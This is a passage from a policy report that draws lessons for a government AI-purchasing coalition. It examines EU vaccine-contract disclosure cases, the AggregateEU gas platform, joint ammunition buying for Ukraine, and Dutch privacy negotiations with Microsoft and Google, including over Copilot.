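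Indemnity is also probably worth less to AI developers than it was to vaccine makers, who were about to give a new product to hundreds of millions of people. Developers already limit what their customers can recover, and the new directive has only begun to expose them to claims from injured people. With the 1% yearly risk in the example, €450 million of cover is worth about €4.5 million a year to the supplier. Nearly seven years of such cover would match the cost of the €30 million testing arrangement discussed earlier. A developer that greatly fears one large judgment might value the cover more, but most coalitions would have to offer money or guaranteed orders as well.

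## Secret contracts and the court cases over them

When the European Commission published its COVID-19 vaccine contracts, it blacked out many terms, including parts of the clauses under which governments would reimburse the makers for damages. Members of the European Parliament and private citizens sued to read the rest. A journalist later sued over text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. An AI coalition with the Commission as lead buyer would be subject to the same disclosure law.

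### The right to see EU documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Its stated aim is "the widest possible access", and applicants don't have to explain why they want a document. The institution must release it unless one of the exceptions in Article 4 applies. An applicant who is refused can ask the institution to reconsider, and then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman. If the institution misses its deadline for reconsidering, its silence counts as a refusal.

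One exception protects companies' commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU General Court explained in *Auken and Others v Commission* (2024) that the harm to the company need not be serious. But information about a company's business doesn't qualify automatically. The institution has to show how disclosure would specifically and actually cause harm, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.

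Under the privacy exception, by contrast, anyone who wants an official's name must show that they need it for a specific purpose in the public interest. If disclosure might harm the official, the institution then weighs that harm against the purpose.

### What the Commission blacked out

On 20 January 2021 six MEPs, among them Margrete Auken, asked the Commission for all the vaccine contracts. By June it had released nine documents with many passages redacted. The MEPs asked it to reconsider, partly because much of the material was already public. The prices in all the advance purchase agreements had leaked between December 2020 and April 2021, along with the full agreements with AstraZeneca, Moderna, and Pfizer and BioNTech. The Commission missed its deadline, and five of the MEPs sued in October. In February 2022, almost 13 months after the first request, the Commission released 13 documents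 with fewer redactions.

The second case, Courtois, began in May 2021, when two lawyers acting for 86,000 petitioners asked for the contracts and for the negotiators' names and declarations of interests. *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2026), by an adviser to the EU's highest court, recounts that the Commission found 22 declarations but sent the lawyers only one, without the name. The Commission said the others differed only in name, signature and date. It also refused to release any part of 17 draft term sheets.

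The redactions covered prices, delivery schedules, advance payments, production sites, subcontractors, intellectual property, indemnities, rules for donating or reselling doses, and even some definitions. The Commission redacted the definition of "wilful misconduct" in the AstraZeneca contract, although the vaccine contracts denied makers reimbursement for harm caused by such misconduct. It also redacted the definition of "best reasonable efforts" in two contracts with Pfizer and BioNTech, so readers could not tell how hard the companies had promised to try.

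### Which redactions the General Court annulled

The General Court, which hears such cases first, ordered the Commission to produce the complete contracts in the MEPs' case so that the judges could read the hidden passages. On 17 July 2024 the court partly annulled the Commission's decisions in both cases.

The Commission had given three reasons for hiding parts of the indemnity clauses. It feared that people who knew the limits of a company's cover would bring unjustified lawsuits, that competitors would use gaps in that cover in their advertising, and that the company's reputation would suffer. The judges replied that a patient's right to sue does not depend on whether a government later reimburses the company. They also found that publication was unlikely to give one vaccine maker an advantage over another, because all of them had obtained broadly similar clauses. They rejected the argument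 about reputation for much the same reasons.

The Commission lost on the definitions because its decision gave no reason for withholding them, and the reasons its lawyers offered in court came too late. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release, the Commission also hadn't adequately explained what harm publishing the rules on donations and resales would cause.

The Commission warned that naming the negotiators could lead to harassment, particularly by conspiracy theorists. The General Court accepted that unwanted contact was a real risk, but found that the Commission had not weighed the interests properly. Citizens cannot check a negotiator's declaration of no conflict of interest if it is anonymous.

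The judges upheld the redactions of production sites, subcontractors, intellectual property, advance payments and delivery schedules against the MEPs' challenge. They reasoned that a company's choice of sites and subcontractors is part of its business strategy, and that this information was less than two years old when the Commission withheld it. Most of the contracts were also still running. The MEPs pointed out that the Commission had put a map of vaccine production online, but the map did not show the sites named in these contracts. They also argued that an overriding public interest required disclosure, but this argument did not get any of these passages released.

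The Commission stressed that the court had upheld the lawsuits "only partially", according to TheNigeriaLawyer's *EU court rules Commission wrongly redacted Covid vaccine deal details*. That is fair, because the rulings depended heavily on the reasons the Commission had given and do not make any type of clause permanently public. If the Commission had explained in its decision why it was hiding a definition, the redaction might have survived.

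### The Commission's appeals

The Commission appealed both judgments to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as cases C-631/24 P and C-632/24 P. On 11 June 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the judges to reject the Commission's arguments on indemnities and on the negotiators' names. At the court's request, he examined only three of the seven grounds of appeal. The other four include the Commission's objections on the definitions and on donations and resales.

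The Commission had argued that disciplinary bodies and prosecutors, not individuals, should check officials for conflicts of interest. It added that the negotiators were technical staff who reported to the steering board. Rantos answered that EU law lets anyone request such data for a purpose in the public interest, and that officials must be impartial at every stage, including technical ones.

He also found the warning about a wave of lawsuits unsubstantiated. The Commission had pointed out that more than 70% of Europeans had received at least one dose. That figure measures how many people could conceivably sue, not whether reading an indemnity clause would make any of them sue.

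Rantos's opinion does not bind the judges, who were only beginning their deliberations in June, according to the EU Court of Justice's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). As of early December 2026, nearly six years after the MEPs' first letter, the court appears not to have ruled.

### The Pfizer text messages

In April 2021 *The New York Times* reported that von der Leyen and Bourla had exchanged texts and calls for a month while the EU was arranging its largest vaccine order. Its journalist Matina Stevi asked the Commission in May 2022 for all text messages the two had exchanged since the start of 2021. The Commission replied that it held no such documents.

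EU courts presume that such a statement is true, but an applicant can rebut it with relevant and consistent evidence. The institution must then plausibly explain why it cannot produce the documents. Stevi had the newspaper article and transcripts of her interviews with both Bourla and von der Leyen. Bourla had told her that von der Leyen sent him her phone number and that they texted when they had something to discuss.

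The Commission's explanations were vague. It told the court it had "never denied" that the two had exchanged texts, but at the hearing it would neither confirm nor deny this. It suggested the messages were only used to arrange calls, and that it had not registered them because they contained nothing important or lasting. It could not tell the judges whether anyone had searched von der Leyen's phone. It assumed she had since received a new one, but did not know whether the old phone's contents had been transferred.

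On 14 May 2025 the court annulled the refusal in case T-36/23. It found that the Commission had breached its duty of good administration by failing to explain plausibly what had happened to the messages, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025). Institutions must keep records of their work as far as possible, and they cannot make the right of access meaningless by leaving documents unregistered. But the court did not order the Commission to release the messages, which may no longer exist. The European Parliament later rejected a motion of no confidence in von der Leyen, the German news agency DPA reported in June 2026.

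The missing messages were a problem for the buyers as well as the public. When the head of the lead buyer negotiates by text message, coalition members have no record of what either side offered. An AI coalition could require a written note of every contact with a supplier about the contract and let all members read it.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can get a coalition a lower price. Suppose a developer sells €100 million of services a year to a coalition and €900 million to other governments. A secret 10% discount for the coalition costs the developer €10 million. If the price becomes public and governments accounting for half of the other sales get the same discount, the developer loses another €45 million, so it would resist a public discount much more than a secret one.

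This argument is weaker for safety terms. The €30 million testing arrangement costs the same however many governments benefit from it. If other governments read about it and ask for the same protection, the developer can point to the tests it already allows. It would lose money only if they insisted on sending their own testers.

Negotiators also need to speak freely. They may suggest a concession and later withdraw it, and they will be more cautious if they expect the press to report it. The access regulation allows for this with a separate exception for documents whose release would seriously undermine a decision the institution has not yet taken. The need to speak freely is a good reason to protect drafts during the talks, but it hardly applies to a signed contract.

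Secrecy may also have helped the Commission sign the vaccine contracts quickly. It negotiated them one by one in an emergency, and companies might have taken longer to agree if they had expected full publication. The Commission said that after it signed, the contracts' own legal requirements limited what it could publish, and that a breach could have led to damages claims at taxpayers' expense. Those limits were a real constraint by 2021, but the Commission had agreed to them when it signed.

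A coalition could avoid the problem by agreeing on the public version of the contract before signing, with a reason and an expiry date for each redaction. The supplier would then know what it was agreeing to publish. In *Transparency victory*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Hinds (2024) similarly regretted that the Commission had no measures for publishing information without waiting for requests.

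### What an AI coalition could publish

The vaccine cases are a rough guide to how an AI contract would fare under the same law:

| Part of an AI contract | Nearest vaccine precedent | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and indemnities | General Court annulled the redactions | Publish at signature |
| Who may test a model, and for how long before release | Commission fully published the clauses on checks and audits in eight of 13 documents | Publish at signature |
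| Notice before the supplier withdraws or changes a model | No close precedent | Publish at signature |
| Prices and advance payments | Redactions of advance payments stood | Publish after the contract ends |
| Planned release dates | Redactions of delivery schedules stood | Publish after release |
| Data centre sites and subcontractors | Redactions of production sites stood | Withhold |
| Vulnerabilities that testers find | No close precedent | Publish a summary once it is safe |

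An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a government has four weeks to test each model. Publishing that period would also make it easier to enforce. If the developer released a model after one week, journalists and rival companies could notice the breach, and the coalition would find it harder to overlook. Hospitals and other users could also plan around a published notice period.

Publication would also show whether a coalition had used its buying power to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. Defence ministries might want to keep a model's permitted uses secret, and they would have good reason to do so for particular operations. Hiding the general rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons is harder to justify, because those rules determine how governments may treat their own citizens.

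Vulnerability findings need protection. A report might describe a prompt that gets a model to help design a pathogen, or a weakness in the servers that store its weights. Publishing either before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Publishing may still be unsafe after a fix, since a prompt that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's. Details of guards, networks and access controls should stay secret while they are in use. Regulation 1049/2001 has a separate exception for public security and defence, which no public interest in disclosure can override.

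A supplier could call a test result a security matter because it is embarrassing. A coalition could let the testing body decide what to withhold after hearing from the supplier, and require that body to explain the specific harm that disclosure would cause. The coalition could still publish that a test took place, what kind of risk it covered, and whether the developer had fixed the flaws before release.

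Regulation 1049/2001 binds only EU institutions, so a coalition that included Canada or Japan would also have to comply with those countries' disclosure laws. If every member held a copy of the contract, an applicant could request it from the government with the broadest disclosure law. The members would do better to agree on one public version than to defend different redactions in several courts.

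### Comparing terms across contracts

A developer knows the terms of every contract it has signed, while each government may know only its own. Suppose the developer gives one government eight weeks to test a model and offers a coalition four. If the first contract is secret, the coalition's negotiators may believe four weeks is the most any buyer can get. Secrecy also makes a most-favoured-customer clause harder to enforce.

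Even the European Court of Auditors had to judge the terms of the EU's vaccine purchases without seeing the British and American contracts.

Governments can solve much of this without publishing anything. Before talks begin, members of an AI coalition could show one another their existing contracts with the developer, including prices. Confidentiality clauses in those contracts may forbid this, and the developer has little reason to waive them. New contracts could include a right to share all terms with other governments that buy from the same company. Even a government with no immediate plan to join a coalition would benefit from that right, which it would need to find out whether its own terms were good.

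## Joint buying of gas and of ammunition

In 2023 the EU tried joint purchasing twice more, for gas and for artillery ammunition. With gas, the Commission added up companies' demand but didn't require any of them to buy. With ammunition, governments had a budget and placed orders, but European factories couldn't make enough shells in time.

### How AggregateEU worked

Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe sharply in 2022, just as new EU rules required countries to fill their gas stores before winter. European buyers bid against one another, and wholesale prices rose from the usual €25 or so per megawatt-hour to above €300. The Commission launched AggregateEU in April 2023 so that buyers would pool their demand instead. By then prices had already fallen to between €25 and €50 (Csercsik, Takácsné Tóth and colleagues, 2026, *A Model-Based Analysis of the AggregateEU Mechanism*).

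The buyers were companies, such as utilities, traders and large industrial users. Governments had to ensure that companies in their countries requested gas equal to at least 15% of the national storage target, though the companies didn't have to buy it. *EU Joint Purchasing of Gas* (Barnes, 2023), an assessment for the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, puts this minimum at 13.5 billion cubic metres (bcm) for the whole EU, which normally uses about 400 bcm a year.

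Each round began with buyers telling the platform how much gas they wanted, where and when, but not at what price. PRISMA, the pipeline-capacity auction company that ran the platform, screened out abusive requests, added up the rest for each delivery point and published the totals. Non-Russian suppliers then offered quantities at a price. If they offered more than buyers had requested at a delivery point, the platform took the cheapest offers first. It split every successful offer among all the buyers there, in proportion to what each had requested.

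Suppose two buyers request 6 and 4 units of gas at the same terminal. One supplier offers 5 units at €30 each, and another offers 10 at €32. The platform accepts all 5 of the cheaper units and 5 of the more expensive ones. It matches the larger buyer with each supplier for 3 units and the smaller buyer with each for 2, so each buyer can buy half of its request at the lower price.

After that, buyers and suppliers negotiated in private. They could agree on a different price from the one offered, or make no deal. The European Commission describes the resulting contracts as voluntary and outside AggregateEU.

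This last step undid most of the pooling. A supplier that failed to agree with one buyer lost only that buyer's purchase, just as it would have without the platform. Companies could negotiate as a group or appoint a central buyer, but the rules did not exempt them from EU competition law. Csercsik and colleagues cite a critique by the economists Le Coq and Paltseva, who argued that the buying power of the pooled demand is never used when matches are non-binding.

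### How much gas companies bought

The platform ran five rounds for short-term deliveries and two for deliveries over about five years. Csercsik and colleagues list the volumes:

| Round | Requested (bcm) | Offered (bcm) | Matched (bcm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, April–May 2023 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 10.9 |
| Short-term, June–July 2023 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Short-term, September–October 2023 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
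| Short-term, November–December 2023 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Short-term, March 2024 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mid-term, February 2024 | 33.7 | 97.4 | 33.7 |
| Mid-term, March 2025 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 20.0 |

The European Commission reports that companies requested more than 55 bcm across the short-term rounds and that the platform matched more than 43 bcm, which the Commission calls an excellent result. Interest in short-term gas had almost vanished by March 2024, when supplies were more secure. In the first mid-term round, suppliers offered nearly three times what 19 companies had requested. They may have valued several years of demand more than one winter's, although their offers were not binding either.

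Companies seem to have bought far less gas. In 2024 the Financial Times' *EU joint gas-buying effort fails to ignite market* cited three people with knowledge of confidential data, who said companies had reported signing contracts for only around 1 bcm of the 43 bcm. Companies didn't have to report their contracts, which are commercially sensitive, so the true figure could be considerably higher. But two of the energy companies the newspaper asked, including Norway's Equinor, said taking part had not led to any deals.

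The European Court of Auditors (2024) could not settle the question because the Commission had no right to see the contracts. The Commission did not know whether companies had bought alone or in groups, or whether they had paid less than on an ordinary gas exchange. The auditors could not determine what AggregateEU offered beyond those exchanges, and they found no market failure that it addressed. Price gaps between European countries, one possible reason to intervene, had already narrowed by the time AggregateEU started.

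The auditors did find that the platform attracted the companies it was meant for. Two-thirds of those seeking gas were small, meaning they operated in a single country or sold gas locally. Barnes doubts that even these companies needed it, since traders already bought large cargoes and resold the gas in smaller amounts. He argues that a landlocked country's problem in the crisis was a shortage of pipeline capacity, which matching buyers with sellers could not fix.

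Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the Commission hired to review the scheme, was somewhat more favourable. Its summary of the study, *Frontier supports European Commission review of common gas purchasing*, reports that AggregateEU may have helped companies find new trading partners. At least nine buyers reported matches with suppliers they had never dealt with, according to passages of the full study that Csercsik and colleagues quote. Frontier Economics could not tell whether those companies would have met anyway, or whether they went on to sign contracts. Based on limited feedback about prices, it judged that prices under the scheme were unlikely to have been very different from those in the wider market.

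Frontier Economics saw more promise in joint buying of cobalt, a market with a few dominant suppliers and demand that should grow quickly. The consultancy thinks pooling demand could increase the EU's buyer power to some extent, possibly with binding bids. Frontier AI also has few suppliers and fast-growing demand, so cobalt may be a closer comparison than gas, which European companies can already buy from many sellers on exchanges.

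### Why companies might request too much

Companies could submit requests on AggregateEU for free and were not bound by them, so they had a reason to ask for more gas than they needed, in several places, and keep only the best matches. Requests for Czechia equalled 157% of the country's yearly gas consumption, those for Greece 119%, and those for Germany less than 5%. Overbidding might explain part of the high totals, but some rounds covered deliveries over more than a year, and traders may have planned to resell gas to neighbouring countries.

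Csercsik and colleagues built a game-theory model of how overbidding affects trade. Each company bids either for the quantity it wants to buy or sell, or for up to twice as much, spread over more delivery points. After the platform announces the matches, each company keeps the ones it prefers and drops the rest.

Overbidding sometimes helps. In one example, a buyer and a supplier prefer different terminals but have the same second choice. They never meet if each bids only at its favourite, but they trade if both also bid at their second choice.

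In another example, overbidding halves the amount of gas traded. Two buyers each need one unit of gas. An expensive supplier has two units to sell and a cheap one has one. When everyone bids honestly, each buyer buys a unit from the expensive supplier. When everyone bids double, the platform announces four units of matches, because each buyer now has a match with each supplier. Both buyers drop the expensive supplier for the cheap one, which can serve only one of them. The other has already given up its alternative, so the companies trade only one unit. Their combined gains fall by a third, even though the volume of matches has doubled.

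Honest bidding is also hard to sustain in this model, because a company never loses by overbidding when everyone else is honest, and may gain. The result depends on companies dropping their matches at the same moment. Real companies negotiate over weeks, so a disappointed buyer could often go back to the supplier it had turned down. The model can explain how 43 bcm of matches could shrink to a small volume of sales, but it cannot establish that overbidding was the reason, because nobody outside the companies knows which matches became contracts.

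The paper suggests adding a binding round, in which companies could revise their earlier bids only within limits, such as 50%. It also suggests forbidding suppliers from offering more than they have, so that buyers could count on every match. A third option is for buyers to make offers in stages, with suppliers holding the best offers they have received until no buyer wants to make another. A group of governments collecting forecasts of its AI needs would have the same problem, because a ministry that loses nothing by overstating its needs will report its most ambitious plans.

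### From matching to buying

The EU kept the mechanism despite these doubts. A 2024 regulation requires the Commission to run a permanent, voluntary system for pooling gas demand, according to the European Commission's *EU Energy and Raw Materials Platform*. In October 2025 the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, announced a relaunch aimed at companies in central, eastern and south-eastern Europe, according to The Financial Express' *EU to pool companies' demand to buy more non-Russian gas*. Some countries there still relied on Russian gas, and the EU was preparing to ban all imports of it by January 2028. Enerdata's *The European Commission restarts joint gas procurement scheme* describes the same design as before. There appear to be no published figures on what the companies bought.

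Another price shock has since pushed the Commission towards a stronger version of the scheme. Gas prices in Europe rose by 140% between February and early October 2026 (Ulvin, 2026, *Von der Leyen*). On 6 October von der Leyen proposed that oil and gas buyers purchase through a single market operator so that they would stop competing with one another. She told the European Parliament that the EU had pooled demand before and that the model worked. There is little evidence that it did, but a single operator with authority to sign contracts would at least fix the weakness of the original scheme, in which every company bargained alone.

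### A million shells in twelve months

Ukraine was running short of artillery shells in early 2023. On 20 March EU ministers agreed to supply it with a million rounds within 12 months, using a plan with three tracks:

- **Donations from stock.** The EU set aside €1 billion to reimburse governments for ammunition and missiles they had already given or would give by the end of May.
- **Joint orders.** Another €1 billion would help pay for new 155-millimetre shells, NATO's standard artillery calibre. Governments could order them through the European Defence Agency or through a member state acting as lead buyer.
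- **Money for factories.** The Act in Support of Ammunition Production (ASAP), which the EU adopted in July 2023, offered manufacturers €500 million to expand.

Donations produced the quickest results. Governments gave about 220,000 rounds in the first few months, but they could not keep this up without emptying their own stockpiles.

The joint orders started slowly. By October 2023 the European Defence Agency had signed eight framework contracts with manufacturers, and seven governments had ordered shells under them. Late that year Reuters reported that governments had promised a million shells but had ordered only about 60,000 through the agency. Many governments preferred to use their own contracts. Germany, for example, let other countries join its orders from Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker. In June 2024 it signed a framework contract with the company worth up to €8.5 billion,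 which Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands could also use.

By the deadline in March 2024 the EU had supplied only about half of the million rounds. In January its foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, had forecast 524,000. The total reached about 980,000 in November 2024 and passed a million around the end of the year, roughly nine months late. For 2025, Borrell's successor, Kaja Kallas, set a target of two million rounds, and by the end of August she said governments had met 80% of it. All these totals include donations and national purchases, so they are weak evidence of how much joint ordering contributed.

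### Why orders did not produce shells

European factories had spent decades making small quantities for peacetime armies. To expand, manufacturers needed new machines and trained workers, and they wanted several years of orders before investing in either. They also needed explosives and propellant powder, which were scarce. When the Commission chose 31 projects for the ASAP money in March 2024, it gave about three-quarters of the funds to powder and explosives and much less to shells. That was probably sensible, since more shell factories are of little use without powder, but the new plants would take a year or more to increase supply.

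In November 2023 Borrell said that European manufacturers were exporting about 40% of the shells they made to countries outside the EU, often under existing contracts. He urged governments to get them to put Ukraine first. In its draft of ASAP, the Commission had sought the power to require companies to fill certain orders first, much as the US government did for vaccines under the Defense Production Act. Member states did not want to give the Commission that power over their arms industries, and the final law left the power out.

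Supply was nearly fixed, so extra money mostly raised prices. Admiral Rob Bauer, who then chaired NATO's Military Committee, said in September 2023 that the price of a 155-millimetre shell had risen from about €2,000 before the invasion to €8,000. Buying together could stop EU governments from outbidding one another, but they would still compete with buyers in the rest of the world.

### The dispute over European makers

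The EU announced its target before it had settled who could supply the shells. France wanted the joint orders to go to European manufacturers, to strengthen Europe's arms industry. Other governments, including Poland, worried that strict rules would delay deliveries to Ukraine. The governments argued for weeks over whether a shell with some parts made elsewhere counted as European. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, publicly called the delay frustrating.

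Ministers reached a compromise in early May 2023. The money could pay only for shells from companies based in the EU or Norway, which had to do the final assembly there, but their supply chains could extend further. The argument had taken about six weeks of a twelve-month plan. The delay probably did less harm than the lack of powder and factories, but the compromise ruled out buying finished shells from countries that had them in stock.

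In February 2024 the Czech president, Petr Pavel, told the Munich Security Conference that Czech officials had located about 800,000 shells outside the EU, 500,000 of them 155-millimetre and 300,000 of the Soviet 122-millimetre calibre. He said they could reach Ukraine within weeks if other countries paid. More than a dozen did, including Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Canada. Czechia handled the purchases with help from Czech arms companies that knew the sellers. It kept most of the countries of origin secret because some did not want Russia to know they were supplying Ukraine.

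The first deliveries arrived in June 2024, later than Pavel had suggested. By the end of the year the initiative had supplied about 1.5 million large-calibre rounds, about 500,000 of them 155-millimetre shells. It supplied around 1.8 million more in 2025. Andrej Babiš criticised the initiative as overpriced and opaque while in opposition. After he became prime minister, his government decided in January 2026 to keep coordinating it but stop contributing Czech money.

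The initiative did well partly because it was looser than the EU's arrangement. A country joined by paying, so no government could hold up the others, and members didn't have to agree on where the shells came from. The initiative also bought existing stocks instead of waiting for new production, so its success is poor evidence that a coalition can get manufacturers to change what they make. The secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check prices, intermediaries' fees or the quality of old shells.

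### Loans that require joint buying

The EU has since made joint purchasing a condition of its defence money. Under EDIRPA, a €300 million programme adopted in October 2023, at least three countries had to buy together to receive a grant. In November 2024 the Commission chose five projects, two of them for 155-millimetre ammunition. The five projects covered purchases worth more than €11 billion, so the grants came to less than 3% of the total. Grants that small can pay for the extra paperwork of buying together, but they probably did not persuade many governments to buy something they had not already planned to.

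SAFE (Security Action for Europe), which the EU adopted in May 2025, is much larger. It lends governments up to €150 billion for defence purchases, including ammunition. At least two countries must normally buy together, though in the first year a government could also use the loans to buy alone. No more than 35% of the cost of a product's components may come from outside the EU, its closest European partners and Ukraine. Nineteen member states applied, and the Commission provisionally allocated the whole sum in September 2025, including almost €44 billion for Poland. Canada negotiated a larger role for its companies, while talks with Britain collapsed that November over how much it should pay.

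A further grant programme, the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), followed in December 2025. It provides €1.5 billion until the end of 2027, with a similar 35% limit on foreign components. At the start of December 2026, nine countries were interested in applying for more money from the loan programme, according to a headline in Euronews' *Brussels set to scrap EU gas storage targets* (2026).

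Under SAFE, a government that buys alone gives up a low-interest loan. AggregateEU offered no such incentive to stay in a joint purchase. The incentive is strongest for countries that pay high interest on their own debt. Germany, which can borrow cheaply, did not apply. A similar fund for AI might therefore fail to attract the wealthy governments whose orders matter most to a developer.

### Commitment, capacity and origin in an AI purchase

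Suppose a coalition tells an AI developer that its members want €1 billion of services, but none of them has to buy. At a profit of 15 cents per euro, the full amount would earn the developer €150 million, enough to justify the €30 million testing arrangement from the earlier example. If the developer expects members to buy less than a fifth of that amount, the testing would cost more than the profit from the sales. If it expects them to buy 2%, the share reported for gas, the expected profit is €3 million.

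The coalition could make a binding order for a little over €200 million of the €1 billion, enough to cover the cost of testing, and members could keep the rest optional. This works only if the commitment brings the developer business it would not otherwise have had, so a ministry's promise to renew licences it cannot do without would offer very little.

Binding orders are less effective when the product is scarce. Computing capacity for AI is tight, and a coalition that waits for a shortage before ordering may find, as Ukraine's allies did with shells, that other customers have already bought the supply. To guarantee service in a shortage, the coalition would have to reserve capacity early and have the developer promise not to sell it to anyone else. A developer can more easily provide access for testing, since examining a model takes far less computing power than serving it to several governments.

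Choosing origin rules is harder for AI than for ammunition. European companies could make shells, given time, so favouring them delayed deliveries but helped to expand production. A coalition that applied SAFE's 35% limit to AI models would exclude the three American developers whose behaviour it most wants to influence. It could reserve some purchases for domestic suppliers, as Rediker proposes, but that money would give it no leverage over the American companies. Members would need to divide the budget between these aims before announcing a joint purchase, or risk repeating the EU's six-week argument in front of the suppliers.

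## How Dutch and EU buyers changed Microsoft's and Google's terms

Since 2018, Dutch public bodies have negotiated together and got Microsoft, Google and Amazon to reduce the privacy risks of their software, partly by limiting what the companies may do with users' data. The software includes an AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Changing a product in this way is closer to what an AI coalition would want than the main aim of joint buyers of vaccines, gas and shells, which was to get enough supply in time.

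The talks are led by SLM Rijk, a team in the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. SLM Rijk negotiates with the three companies for the central government, and its agreements work much like framework contracts. Its 2019 deal with Microsoft covered 300,000 workplaces in ministries, the tax administration, the police, the courts and other public bodies, according to Privacy Company, the Dutch consultancy that tests products for SLM Rijk.

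### How the method works

Both organisations rely on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a structured study of a service's privacy risks. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires one before an organisation handles personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the DPIA finds a high risk that a ministry cannot reduce, the ministry must consult the privacy regulator before using the product.

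A typical round has five steps:

1. SLM or SURF hires outside specialists, who create accounts, try the settings and examine what data the software collects.
2. The specialists rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the matrix that Nas (2023), in *Hands on tips and tricks DPIA DTIA*, presented, a serious consequence is a low risk if its probability is very small, and a high risk otherwise.
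3. SLM or SURF discusses the findings with the supplier and publishes them.
4. If high risks remain, it advises its members not to use the product or the risky feature, and negotiates fixes with deadlines.
5. The specialists test again, and SLM or SURF updates its advice.

Much of the bargaining concerns the supplier's legal role. Under the GDPR, a "processor" may use personal data only on the customer's instructions, while a "controller" decides for itself what to use the data for. The Dutch negotiators want suppliers to act as processors wherever possible, and want the right to audit whether they do.

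The central study also saves work, because each agency can refer to it and assess only its own use of the product. Agencies in other countries often do the full assessment themselves. In February 2026, for example, Denmark's agency for public finances and the state's IT service completed their own 245-page study of Copilot (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse*, 2026).

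### Microsoft Office, 2018–2019

On 7 November 2018 the justice ministry published a study of diagnostic data, the information that Office sends Microsoft about how people use the software. The study identified eight privacy risks. SLM had agreed on an improvement plan with Microsoft before publication, and it negotiated binding terms in April and May 2019.

SLM described the result in an August 2019 memo, available in translation as PONT Data&Privacy's *Memo* (2019). Microsoft could not use the state's data for profiling, market research or advertising without written instructions. SLM could appoint an independent auditor, and Microsoft had to give that auditor access to its systems, facilities and records. The negotiators put these terms in an amendment to the highest-level contract between Microsoft and the state. The terms applied automatically to every agency buying under that contract,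 and no lower-level agreement could change them. Microsoft therefore could not offer one ministry a discount for accepting weaker privacy terms.

Tests in June 2019 confirmed that Microsoft had made the most urgent changes, and ministers told parliament on 1 July that SLM had no privacy objections to the desktop version. In Office Online, however, administrators could not switch off certain features for which Microsoft acted as data controller, although Microsoft had agreed to let them. SLM advised agencies not to use the web or mobile versions until Microsoft had fixed the high risks. Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* reports that Microsoft later promised to deal with six of them.

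### Google Workspace, 2020–2024

Resolving the risks in Google's office suite took longer. The first study found ten high risks (Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden*, 2026). Google responded with measures including a new privacy notice in November 2020, but Privacy Company judged that these had solved only two of the problems (ITPro's *Google rebuffs claims that Workspace is embedded with data protection risks*). The government then took the remaining risks to the Dutch privacy regulator (Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace*).

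In July 2021 SLM, working with SURF and the schools' cooperative SIVON, negotiated a new agreement with Google. Google agreed to act as a processor for most data, with three permitted purposes. It kept seven purposes of its own, such as billing and detecting abuse, instead of the 17 in its general cloud privacy notice. Google also had to complete a list of technical changes by 9 June 2023.

Nas and Terra (2024), in *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*, compared each promise with what Google had done. They concluded that Google had either removed each of the nine high risks on the 2021 list or reduced it to low. Some fixes were modest. For example, Google built a tool that lets administrators see diagnostic data, but only from the previous 24 hours. Google had not yet fulfilled its promise to keep all relevant legal information permanently available to users. It committed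 to a new date, which the public version of the report omits.

*New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise* (2024) describes five new problems that the retest also found and that could have become high risks. Google had added Smart Compose, a machine-learning feature that suggests text, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the negotiated terms covered it until Google confirmed that they did. A test user who had just created an account also got seven screens of questions about personalised advertising. Google took no measures against such surveys, so the testers recommended that agencies tell staff not to answer them.

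Almost three years passed between the agreement and the final report in May 2024. A delay that long would be a serious problem with frontier AI, because developers release new models every few months. A test of one version may be out of date before the buyer has negotiated the fixes, so a coalition would need to agree in advance on what triggers a new test.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024–2026

Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and it can draw on an organisation's own files and emails. SURF's study found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. SLM also found four high risks. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo dated 18 December, attributes them mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. SLM had contacted Microsoft repeatedly and suggested solutions, but Microsoft had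 made no concrete commitments.

SLM told agencies that they could not yet use Copilot lawfully, though limited pilots could continue. SURF also advised its members against using it, and said it would withdraw the advice if Microsoft took suitable measures.

Microsoft's chief technology officer for Office products, Aleš Holeček, then sent SLM a letter with commitments on all four risks, each due by 4 April 2025. Belghmidi, in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*, published the text. SURF released its reassessment in September 2025:

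| High risk in December 2024 | Microsoft's commitment for 4 April 2025 | SURF's rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People could not get adequate access to data about themselves | Look into a better format for replies to access requests and provide a reading guide | Low |
| Customers could not see or control what data Microsoft needed to run Copilot | Give more detailed categories of data, with their purposes and typical retention periods | Low |
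| Microsoft kept diagnostic data for too long | Keep it for at most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |
| Copilot could produce inaccurate personal data | Discuss an industry standard, explain its own practices and investigate ways for customers to check accuracy | Medium |

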